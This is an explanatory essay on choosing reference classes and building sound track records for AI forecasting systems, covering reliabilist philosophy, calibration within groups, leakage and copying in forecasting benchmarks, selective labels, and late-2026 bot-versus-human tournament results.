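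Reliabilists face the same difficulty, known as the generality problem, which came up earlier with the person who accepts only some of the forecaster's predictions. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, illustrate it with Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. He forms this belief only once, so that event can be reliable only as an instance of some type of process, and it is an instance of many types. Believing what the local newspaper prints is probably reliable, and believing whatever one reads is probably less so. The type that contains only this one event is perfectly reliable if Jones has won and perfectly unreliable if he hasn't.

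The epistemologist Richard Feldman pointed out that a theory can make its types too narrow or too broad. If each type has only one member, a belief counts as reliably formed whenever it is true. If the types are too broad, good and bad beliefs get the same verdict, as they would if the invented forecaster's 90% success rate applied equally to economic indicators and armed conflicts. Feldman and Earl Conee later asked for a principled way of choosing the type that also gives plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and they doubted that reliabilists could find one. Several philosophers have replied that other theories of justification need such a principle just as much.

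The choice of subclass sometimes makes no difference. Dutant and Olsson note that a reliabilist doesn't need a single type if the candidate types are all reliable or all unreliable. Similarly, a user who is willing to act on any forecast with a success rate above 75% can act on this one without choosing between 90%, 88% and 79%. A user who needs 85% does have to choose, because only the first two rates are high enough.

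### Narrow classes and homogeneous classes

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. For the new election, this gives a success rate of 79%, provided that 100 cases are enough. If four of the local elections were run-offs and the forecaster was right about all four, the narrower class "local run-offs" would have a success rate of 100%, but four cases are too few for that rate to be reliable. Confidence intervals show how uncertain each rate is, which helps in deciding how far to narrow the class.

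The rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the earlier question about a government falling during a civil war. The right success rate to use would be the one for questions about both elections and conflicts, but the forecaster may never have answered such a question. The rule can also waste evidence. If an assessor divides the local elections by the day of the week people voted, the classes become narrower and the rates less certain, probably for no benefit.

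Wesley Salmon's rule, published in 1971, avoids this waste by dividing a class only where the division matters. Let A be a class, B the outcome of interest and C some further feature. C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

A class is homogeneous if no admissible feature is relevant to B within it, where B here is "the forecast was correct". Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. The class of elections is not homogeneous, since the success rate is 94% for national elections and 79% for local ones. The class of local elections may be homogeneous. If the success rate doesn't vary with the day of the vote, the assessor has no reason to divide the class by day and can keep all 100 cases together.

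A record can show only that a class may have no relevant divisions left. Dutant and Olsson mention a distinction between a class that no relevant feature divides, a class that no known feature divides, and a class that no feature divides in a way anyone could use. An assessor who has tried region, polling and the number of candidates, and has found no difference larger than chance would produce, has shown only that none of those features matters much, so the 79% is still provisional.

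There can also be more than one broadest homogeneous class. In an example adapted from Dutant and Olsson, a forecaster is always right about questions that have a recent poll or an active betting market, and always wrong about questions that have neither. The questions with a poll and the questions with a market are each a homogeneous class, and neither class contains the other. Any class that contains both is either just the two combined or also includes questions that the forecaster gets wrong. A new question with both a poll and a market therefore belongs to more than one candidate class.

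Having two candidate classes is less of a problem for an assessor, who needs only the success rate, than for a reliabilist who wants one type of process and may have to choose between them. If the rule allows the combined class "questions with a poll or a market", that class is the broadest, and its rate is also 100%. If the rule doesn't allow it, the two classes still have the same rate, because both include the questions with a poll and a market, and a homogeneous class has the same rate in all its parts.

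### How reliability can collapse into truth

In 2004, James Beebe used Salmon's idea to answer the generality problem. As Dutant and Olsson report, he first required that all members of a type solve the same information-processing problem, use the same procedure to solve it, and have the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same basic mental capacities. He then chose the broadest of these types that is homogeneous with respect to true belief. The type should specify good light, because vision is more reliable in good light than in general, but it should not specify the day of the week, because vision is no better on Wednesdays.

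Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule cannot work as it stands.

1. Take a belief that turned out to be true, and suppose that the rule selects type T for the process behind it. T is then homogeneous.
2. Let T+ be the part of T whose members all produced true beliefs. Its success rate is 100% by definition.
3. T+ meets Beebe's condition about problem, procedure and architecture, because every part of T does.
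4. If T's success rate were below 100%, the feature "produced a true belief" would divide T into parts with different rates, and T would not be homogeneous. This contradicts step 1.
5. T's success rate is therefore 100%.
6. For a belief that turned out to be false, the same argument applies to the part of T whose members all produced false beliefs, and T's success rate must be 0%.

Either the rule selects no type, or every true belief counts as reliable and every false one as unreliable. In the second case, beliefs from wishful thinking would be justified whenever they happened to be true. In the forecasting example, "local elections" would not be homogeneous, because it can be divided into the 79 correct forecasts and the 21 wrong ones.

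Ignoring small differences in success rate doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose that a feature counts only if it changes the success rate by at least a set minimum, which is less than 50 percentage points. If T's rate is 50% or less, the rate among its correct cases, which is 100%, is at least 50 points higher. If T's rate is above 50%, the rate among its wrong cases, which is 0%, is more than 50 points lower. So either being correct or being wrong always counts as a feature. Dutant and Olsson show that the collapse also occurs if a feature counts only when it moves the rate across the threshold for being reliable.

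Salmon had anticipated the problem, but Beebe left out Salmon's solution, which was to divide a class only by features that one can determine without reference to the outcome. When someone draws coloured balls from an urn, "every third draw" and "draws made with the left hand" are admissible ways to divide the draws. If the outcome is red, "draws of a red ball" is not admissible, and neither is a roundabout description of the same colour. Under this restriction, "produced a true belief" cannot divide T, so step 4 of the proof fails.

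The restriction does not stop an assessor from making the same mistake with a real record. Suppose she lists the towns where the forecaster got the 21 local elections wrong, then defines a class of local elections in all other towns. Anyone can check whether a town is on the list without knowing who won. But she chose the towns by looking at the outcomes, so the new class's 100% success rate is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster will get the next election right. She needs either to choose her features before she sees the results or to test them on forecasts she didn't use to choose them.

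### The maple-tree objection

Dutant and Olsson argue that the rule still gives the wrong verdicts about justification under Salmon's restriction. In their example, Smith takes any tree with biggish leaves to be a maple. This is a bad method, and a belief he forms with it seems unjustified. But he is much more likely to be right when there are maples nearby, and the restriction allows this feature because "there are maples nearby" does not refer to whether his belief is true. The rule therefore puts his belief in the class of judgements he makes near maples, where his method may count as reliable. If someone objects that this feature is too close to the outcome, there are others, such as "there were maples here a few seconds ago".

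In their view, the problem is that Salmon designed his rule to find the probability of a single event. For that purpose, it makes sense to consider everything that is settled beforehand and affects the outcome. But a high chance of success doesn't show that a belief is justified, because even a bad method can have one when circumstances happen to favor it.

This objection is strong against the rule as an account of justification, but weaker against using the rule on a track record, where the user has to know which class a case belongs to. Suppose that 20% of the big-leaved trees in Smith's region are maples, but 95% of those in one park are. If he doesn't know this about the park, he cannot use the 95% figure. If he reads it on a sign at the gate, he is entitled to be 95% confident that a big-leaved tree there is a maple, but this is mainly because of the sign, and his ability to recognize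 big leaves adds little.

A forecaster can have a good record for the same reason. One that always picks the incumbent will do well in elections where the incumbent is far ahead in the polls. Its answers in that class deserve confidence, but anyone who had read the polls could have given them. Comparing the system with a simple rule, such as always picking the leader in the polls, shows whether it adds anything, as with the constant forecast.

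Dutant and Olsson also consider admitting only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. They object that each science has its own categories, and that a combination of categories from two sciences may not be a natural kind in either. The restriction would also be too severe for an assessor, since "local election" is a useful class but hardly a natural kind.

### Measuring reliability over similar inputs

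Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher who works on AI, proposes keeping the type of process broad and measuring its reliability over fewer cases. He considers a user who believes whatever an AI system outputs. The user's mental process is the same for every input, so theories that sort processes by what happens in the believer's mind put all these beliefs into one type. But almost every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually label as some object. It can also get realistic pictures wrong. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) showed a classifier images of vehicles in unusual positions, and it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. For example, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Buijsman thinks that people can still acquire justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, so he concludes that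 only some inputs should count towards reliability.

He restricts the cases to those with similar content, so that a judgement about the label "hammer" depends on the pictures that the system labels as hammers and those that really show hammers. The inputs should also be close to the actual one, meaning that small and plausible changes would turn one into the other. He adds that the system's success over this range must not be accidental.

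Buijsman's proposal is attractive for face classifiers because their accuracy can differ widely between groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that gender classifiers were correct for about 99% of white men but only 65.3% of the group on which they did worst. Under the proposal, a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for other people's faces.

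His argument applies best to users who accept every prediction, since a user who accepts only some follows a different process with its own success rate. Nobody submits static in actual use, so an assessor whose record comes from such use doesn't need to worry about it.

Buijsman says that the range should be reasonably large, but not too large, and gives no more exact size. He needs a minimum because a person who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, and the method would count as reliable if the range contained only that problem. He leaves the account of non-accidental success to future work. He also offers no general measure of closeness. One existing formula divides the difference between two cases on each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adds up the results. But somebody still has to choose the features, so the reference class problem recurs as a problem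 about similarity. If the chosen features leave out the age of the latest poll, for example, an election with a poll from yesterday may count as almost identical to one with a poll from last year.

Höltgen suggests that people learn from experience which similarities matter, and he quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's suspicion that successful prediction teaches us what to count as similar. He also quantifies the earlier point that a large random sample rarely misrepresents its population. If a system's probabilities are too high by an average of 20 percentage points over a whole population, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. These figures don't settle which cases belong to one population, but they let the assessor ask a more definite question than whether two cases are alike.

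### What a group's record means for one member

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within a group does not settle what a score means for each member of the group. She is responding to work on algorithmic fairness, where many writers claim that if a risk score is calibrated within racial groups, a given score means the same thing whatever a person's race.

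In her example, everyone in the table below has a risk score of 8, and the eight groups are the same size. The figures show how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the average is 80% for Black people, for white people and for each age, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 suggests a probability of 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, and 70% if we use all three.

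We could learn what Emily's score means from calibration within racial groups only if race were the right reference class for her and everyone else, so that no further fact about anyone could change the estimate. Hu thinks this is very unlikely. A developer can't solve the problem by calibrating the score within every group, because only a perfect predictor could pass that test. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong. Dutant and Olsson use the same device in their proof. Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many chosen groups at once, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

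Hu adds that anyone who had a method for finding each person's right class would not need the assurance of calibration, since they could look up the outcome rate in that class. An assessor with a subclass record is attempting a less ambitious version of this. By Salmon's rule, the figure to use for Emily is 70%, because sex makes a difference to the rate even among white people of 20. If there are enough cases behind it, 70% is the best-supported figure in the table. But it is still the rate for white women of 20 with a score of 8, and one more fact about Emily could place her in a narrower subclass with a different rate.

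### When two models disagree about individuals

Two models can have equally good records and still give very different probabilities for the same person. Roth and colleagues show how to use the disagreement itself to find a class in which at least one model is wrong. Suppose that models A and B have each given probabilities that the incumbent will win in 1,000 elections, all now resolved. In 200 of them A gave 85% and B gave 60%, and in the rest they agreed. Incumbents won 130 of the 200, or 65%. (These figures are invented.)

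1. Choose ε, the size of difference that counts as a disagreement, and α, the share of cases in which disagreement is tolerable. Let both be 0.1.
2. Find the cases in which the models differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the total, stop. Here they make up 0.2.
3. Separate the cases in which A is higher from those in which B is higher. Here A is always higher.
4. In each set, compare each model's average probability with how often the event happened. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one model must be wrong by more than ε/2. Here A is wrong by 20 percentage points and B by 5.
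5. Take the model and set for which the squared error, multiplied by the set's share of all cases, is largest. Shift that model's probabilities in the set by the amount of the error, and return to step 2. A now gives 65% in the 200 cases, the models differ by only 5 points, and the procedure stops.

The shift lowers A's Brier score over all 1,000 elections by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. In general, a round with an exact shift lowers one model's score by at least αε²/8. Since a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the models must eventually agree on almost all cases. The procedure changes only the models' outputs, so it works even if nobody understands how either model produces them.

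Models that agree on a probability can still be wrong. If it rains on half of all days, the chance of rain may be 50% every day, or it may be 100% on some days and 0% on others in a pattern that nobody can detect. Nobody can tell which is true from rainfall records alone, and if two models both give a 50% chance, there is no disagreement between them to resolve.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data that neither model has trained on. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is 1/(α³ε²), which is 100,000 when α and ε are both 0.1. Roth and colleagues regard this as modest because it doesn't increase with the complexity of the models, but it is a hundred times the invented forecaster's record. Even with that much data, the guarantee is weak for small classes. In a class that makes up a share m of all cases, the reconciled models' average predictions may still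 differ by as much as α/m + ε. For a class with a tenth of the cases, this limit is 1.1, which has no effect because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who takes little comfort from the agreement about everybody else. They suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person, which is practical if there are few of them. An assessor can use the disagreements without completing the procedure. For example, questions on which the two models differ by more than 10 points form a class that a user can recognise before the outcome is known, and the success rate in that class may well be lower than elsewhere.

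### Working rules

None of these proposals identifies the right class in every case, but together they support some practical rules for defining subclasses.

- Use only features that the user can observe, and write down how to decide doubtful cases. The maple trees show that a feature can satisfy Salmon's restriction and still be useless to someone who cannot observe it.
- Choose the features before scoring the predictions, or test them on new ones. The assessor who listed the towns shows what happens otherwise, and Roth and colleagues need fresh data for a similar reason.
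- Start with features that somebody has a reason to think matter, including the content of the prediction, as Buijsman recommends. A system's own stated confidence is worth trying, since it worked reasonably well for AlphaFold2, and so is disagreement with another system.
- Divide a class when its parts have clearly different success rates, and stop when the parts become too small to measure. This combines Salmon's reason for dividing with Reichenbach's reason for stopping. For the new local election, it gives 79%.
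- Separate cases in which mistakes have different costs. Höltgen proves that a user can correctly predict the total benefit from a series of decisions if the probabilities are calibrated within each set of cases that matter equally to the user. Someone who bets $1,000 at even odds on each of 100 local elections, and only small sums on national ones, would expect to make $76,000 on the local elections from the 88% rate for all elections. At 79%, the profit would be $58,000.
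- If two defensible classes give different rates, check whether the decision depends on which one is right. If it does, use the lower rate or ask a person to look at the case. The lower rate is a precaution for when relying on a wrong prediction would be worse than ignoring a correct one. No theory of reference classes requires it.
- Report the class along with the rate. "Right about 79 of 100 local elections" lets a user who knows something more about the new election see what the figure leaves out, which is the information that Hu finds missing when people say what a score means.

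## Collecting predictions and outcomes that can count as evidence

The 79% success rate on local elections is only as reliable as the record of 100 predictions and outcomes behind it, and no choice of subclass will correct errors in that record. The best way to avoid a faulty record is to ask the system questions before anyone knows the answers, then score its predictions once the outcomes are known.

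### A record collected forwards

1. Fix the version of the system, including its instructions and search tools.
2. Write down the questions, the rule that will decide each outcome, and the subclasses to which each question belongs.
3. Choose the scoring rule.
4. Record every prediction with its date and time, and every failure to answer.
5. Have someone who has not seen the predictions decide the outcomes.
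6. Report how many predictions in each subclass have no outcome, and why.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, which followed some of these steps more closely than others. Each question stayed open to the bots for only an hour and a half, so they all forecast with nearly the same news. Metaculus kept its own 65 bots unchanged for the whole season, but outside developers could update theirs. An outside bot's score may therefore combine results from several versions and may not apply to the latest one.

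Missing predictions can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The tournament software rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range, so the worst forecasts of this kind did not lower the bots' scores. One bot had a high enough average score for a top-five place, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked bots by their total score partly for this reason.

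The choice of measure can decide which forecaster looks better, so someone who chose it after seeing the outcomes could favour either one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than 10%, but their forecasts are much more useful.

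Unresolved questions matter because yes and no answers often arrive at different times. Suppose a system is asked whether each of 100 governments will fall this year. Twenty do, ten of them by the end of June. An assessor who stops collecting outcomes then has only ten, all yes. A system that answered yes to every question would have a success rate of 100% at the end of June and 20% at the end of December. The assessor should wait until every question could have resolved either way, though this is impractical when the answers are years away.

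### Answers that leak into past-dated tests

Because a forward record takes months to collect, researchers often use a backtest instead. They give the system only the information available at some past date and ask about events that have happened since. Paleka and colleagues show that the answers can leak into such a test in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gave a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died. A model that could detect that it was 2025 and that the questions were settled could infer that the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by this kind of inference, without forecasting.

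Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in the same set correctly. An assessor can check for this fault by testing a simple program that is given only the wording of the questions. If it does much better than the constant forecast, the wording probably contains clues to the answers.

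Search engines can leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The engine had apparently learned the association later and used it to rank older pages. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Removing pages that contain later facts helps with the second problem but not the first. It is safer to save the pages at the time and search them with a tool that has not been trained on anything later.

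The events may also have been in the model's training data. Developers publish knowledge cutoff dates for their models, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are not guarantees. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the two leaders' meeting that month. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because training must have ended by then. If the success rate falls sharply for events after the release date, that is a sign that the outcomes of earlier events leaked into the training data.

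*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others, gives leakage as one reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters. In one backtest on 177 questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952. The model was ahead only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities, and they did not rescale the crowd's. An informal test on different questions did not reproduce the result.

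### Copied human forecasts

Many test questions come from prediction platforms, so a system may find human forecasts in its training data or through its searches. Paleka and colleagues cite a question on the platform Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it since May 2023. A model that repeated the market's probability would match the crowd without doing any forecasting.

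ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, includes a recent market price in its prompts for market questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) measures how much seeing the price helps. The benchmark's operators run some simple models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested had done significantly worse than the price, and none had done significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

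A good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. The paired runs are better evidence, because only the price differed between them. They also suggest separating questions that have a market price from those that don't. Users most need the system for questions without a price, and its success rate on questions with one may greatly overstate how well it does on them. Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring how far a system improves on the crowd, and Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots.

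### Bets on related questions, and skewed question sets

A forecaster can reach the top of a leaderboard by gambling on one event that affects many questions. Suppose every question in a test has an 80% chance of a yes if party A wins the next election and a 20% chance if party B does, and the parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes A will win gives 80% on every question and can expect a score of 0.16 if A wins and 0.52 if B wins, for an average of 0.34, which is worse than the honest score. But if several gamblers guess differently, one of them will probably come first.

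The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether language models do anything similar, because their forecasts are not very consistent. But a developer who enters many versions of a system and advertises the best may unintentionally benefit from luck in the same way. Such luck shows up as large changes in score from one period to another, so Paleka and colleagues recommend several tests with different starting dates. Questions that depend on the same event also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

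A subclass's success rate can also mislead when most of its questions come from one source. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,353 (52%) were about security and defence. Of these, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase by a given amount. A success rate for "security and defence" would therefore mostly measure skill at answering these templated questions. A user who wanted to know whether a ceasefire would hold could learn little from it. To find such skew, an assessor has to count the sources and templates within each subclass as well as the questions.

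### Outcomes seen only where someone acted

In lending, medicine and criminal justice, an outcome may become known only if somebody acts on the case. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a model predicts that 100 applicants with no credit history would repay a loan. Loan officers interview all 100 and lend to 60, and 54 repay. The model's success rate on the resolved predictions is 90%, but nobody knows whether the other 40 applicants would have repaid.

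| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Model's success rate on all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 54% |
| 20 of 40 | 74% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% |
| 40 of 40 | 94% |

If the officers are good at spotting bad risks, the refused applicants were less likely to repay, and the model's success rate on all 100 is below 90%. The 90% figure is still a fair estimate for applicants whom both the model and an officer approve, so a bank can use it only if it keeps its officers rather than replacing them with the model. If the bank also refuses everyone the model predicts will default, it will never learn which of those predictions were wrong.

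A high share of missing outcomes after one kind of decision is a sign of this fault. The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. If that costs too much, the bank can assign applicants to officers at random and compare lenient officers with strict ones. A lower success rate among the lenient officers' borrowers would suggest that the strict officers were screening out cases the model got wrong. Without either check, the bank can report only that the rate lies between 54% and 94%.

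### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

A prediction can also change what happens. If a model predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, and 80 of them would develop it without early treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings by giving antibiotics, which prevent half of those cases. Only 40 patients develop sepsis, so the model's success rate falls from 80% to 40% because doctors acted on its warnings. A developer who retrained the model on these outcomes might make it rate such patients as safe. The pneumonia model described earlier carried a similar danger for patients with asthma.

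To detect this effect, an assessor can run the system silently for a while and compare its success rate before and after people start to see the predictions. Showing the predictions in some randomly chosen cases and withholding them in others is better, because other things may change between the two periods. Withholding a warning can harm a patient, so a hospital would normally do so only while it did not yet know whether the warnings helped.

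Which rate to use depends on the decision. A doctor considering antibiotics needs to know how often flagged patients develop sepsis without them, while a manager planning beds needs to know how many will develop it after doctors have responded. Most tournament questions don't have this problem, since a bot's forecast of how many cars Tesla will deliver is unlikely to affect the deliveries.

### Generating and resolving questions automatically

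The invented forecaster has only 50 resolved predictions on armed conflicts, and writing good questions to add more is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does most of this work with language models that can search the web. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters.

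The system starts from a "seed", such as a news article. One agent reads the seed, does some research and proposes between one and seven rough questions. Another turns each of these into a precise question with a rule for deciding the outcome. Further agents check whether research and judgement would help in predicting the answer, whether the question is unambiguous, and whether an agent will be able to find the answer. The system keeps only questions that get the highest grade on all three checks, then removes duplicates. In autumn 2025, it generated 14,073 questions from 2,500 seeds and kept 1,499, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December.

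The researchers resolved the questions with three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and added a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, for the 131 questions on which those three disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen outcomes and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have annulled because the permitted sources did not contain the answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%, and estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. A separate group of experts reviewed a sample of 149 questions and accepted only about three quarters of them. They rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting and 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

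Even a few errors in the recorded outcomes matter when a system is very accurate. If one recorded outcome in 20 is wrong at random, a system that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 90.5% of the time. The errors may also not be random. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score of the forecasting models (0.134, against 0.149 for GPT-5 and about 0.21 for the constant forecast), but it also helped to decide the outcomes, so a mistaken assumption could have affected a forecast and its resolution in the same way. Its score is also partly a backtest because the model came out after the question period had started, although the researchers gave it only web research from October.

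The method is promising for subclasses with few cases because the choice of seed articles determines the topic of the questions. The autumn run was not designed for this purpose and produced only 29 questions on elections. At the same yield of about 0.6 questions per seed article, an assessor who wanted another 250 questions on armed conflicts would need roughly 420 articles about them. The yield might be lower for conflicts because it is often hard to establish what happened.

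The new questions would also differ from those a user asks. The checks remove questions that are hard to resolve, which may also be harder to forecast. The remaining questions have easy patterns. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always no. A system could learn this pattern without being able to forecast anything else. Resolution is least reliable when the answer is in a database that agents cannot search, or when an obscure event did not happen and no newspaper reported that it hadn't.

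In a small subclass, a few wrong outcomes could change the conclusion, so it makes sense to generate the questions automatically and resolve them by hand. Manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, so 50 questions would take about 11 hours. That is a modest amount of work to remove most of the errors.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The longest series of live comparisons comes from Metaculus, which sets a team of bots against a team of professionals. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 49% instead of 60%. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson gives the following results in the summer report, from 1 December.

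| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The change between 2025 and 2026 is large, but the change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bots also varied widely in quality, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

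On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests of who is better. Its writer works with the forecasting company Preseen.

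The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the overall leaderboard. The institute cautions that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and that it has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered have resolved. Their published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because harder questions had joined the pool and shifted the scale, although neither their forecasts nor the outcomes had changed. Cassi's score of 76.6 in August was ahead of the superforecasters' score that month, but a reader who compared it with their April score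 would have wrongly concluded that Cassi was behind.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that when new AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. It applies less to the Metaculus comparison, because Metaculus chooses its bot team by performance on one set of questions and scores the team on another.

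### Weak subclasses behind an overall rank

These rankings support a general claim about the best systems but provide little evidence about particular subclasses. Metaculus's spring report breaks the scores down by question type. The bots were behind the professionals on 63 yes/no questions (−2.51) and nine multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and ahead on numerical ones (+3.47). The overall scores were nearly tied partly because they averaged these differences. The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The report warns that the samples are small, and one bad forecast could explain the bots' deficit on the nine multiple-choice questions.

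ForecastBench separates market questions from dataset questions, which its operators generate from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. However, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from data. A high score on market questions could therefore hide poor performance on those that require political judgement.

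Breakdowns by topic are rarer, and the earlier ones by Karkar and Chopra and by Li and colleagues used small samples and older models. A larger breakdown might find patterns like those in human crowd forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on crowd forecasts would probably inherit those biases.

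The time until the outcome also matters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months, and those of Bosse and colleagues within three, so neither set can be used to measure how fast an AI system's success rate falls over a year or two. Conditional questions are probably still a weakness, since the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in November still thought AI systems were worse at them than top superforecasters. These results include no published success rate for a leading system on two-year forecasts about wars, so a user who wants to rely on one for such a forecast would have to start collecting that data.

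## How many cases a subclass needs

The number of forecasts an assessor needs to collect in a neglected subclass depends on what the assessor has to show. A hundred cases are enough to tell a success rate of 79% from a coin toss, but it takes thousands to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases.

### Confidence intervals

The invented forecaster correctly predicted 79 of 100 local elections. That result would be unsurprising if its long-run success rate on such questions were 75% or 83%. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the record reasonably well. A method produces 95% intervals if, over many records, about 95% of the intervals it gives contain the true rate.

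The interval applies to questions beyond the 100 in the record. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. A user with a new question needs generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain. NIST found that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

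For k successes in n cases, the Wilson interval contains every rate r for which

|k/n − r| ≤ 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

If the true success rate is r, the observed rate in a sample of n independent cases typically differs from it by √(r(1 − r)/n). Under a normal distribution, only 5% of samples differ by more than 1.96 times that amount. For 79 successes in 100 cases, the true rates within this limit range from 70% to 86%. At a true rate of 70%, for example, the typical difference is 4.6 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 9 points, which is the gap between 70% and 79%.

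| Subclass | Correct | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic indicators | 665 of 700 | 95% | 93% to 96% |
| Elections | 220 of 250 | 88% | 83% to 91% |
| Local elections | 79 of 100 | 79% | 70% to 86% |
| Armed conflicts | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Local run-offs | 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |

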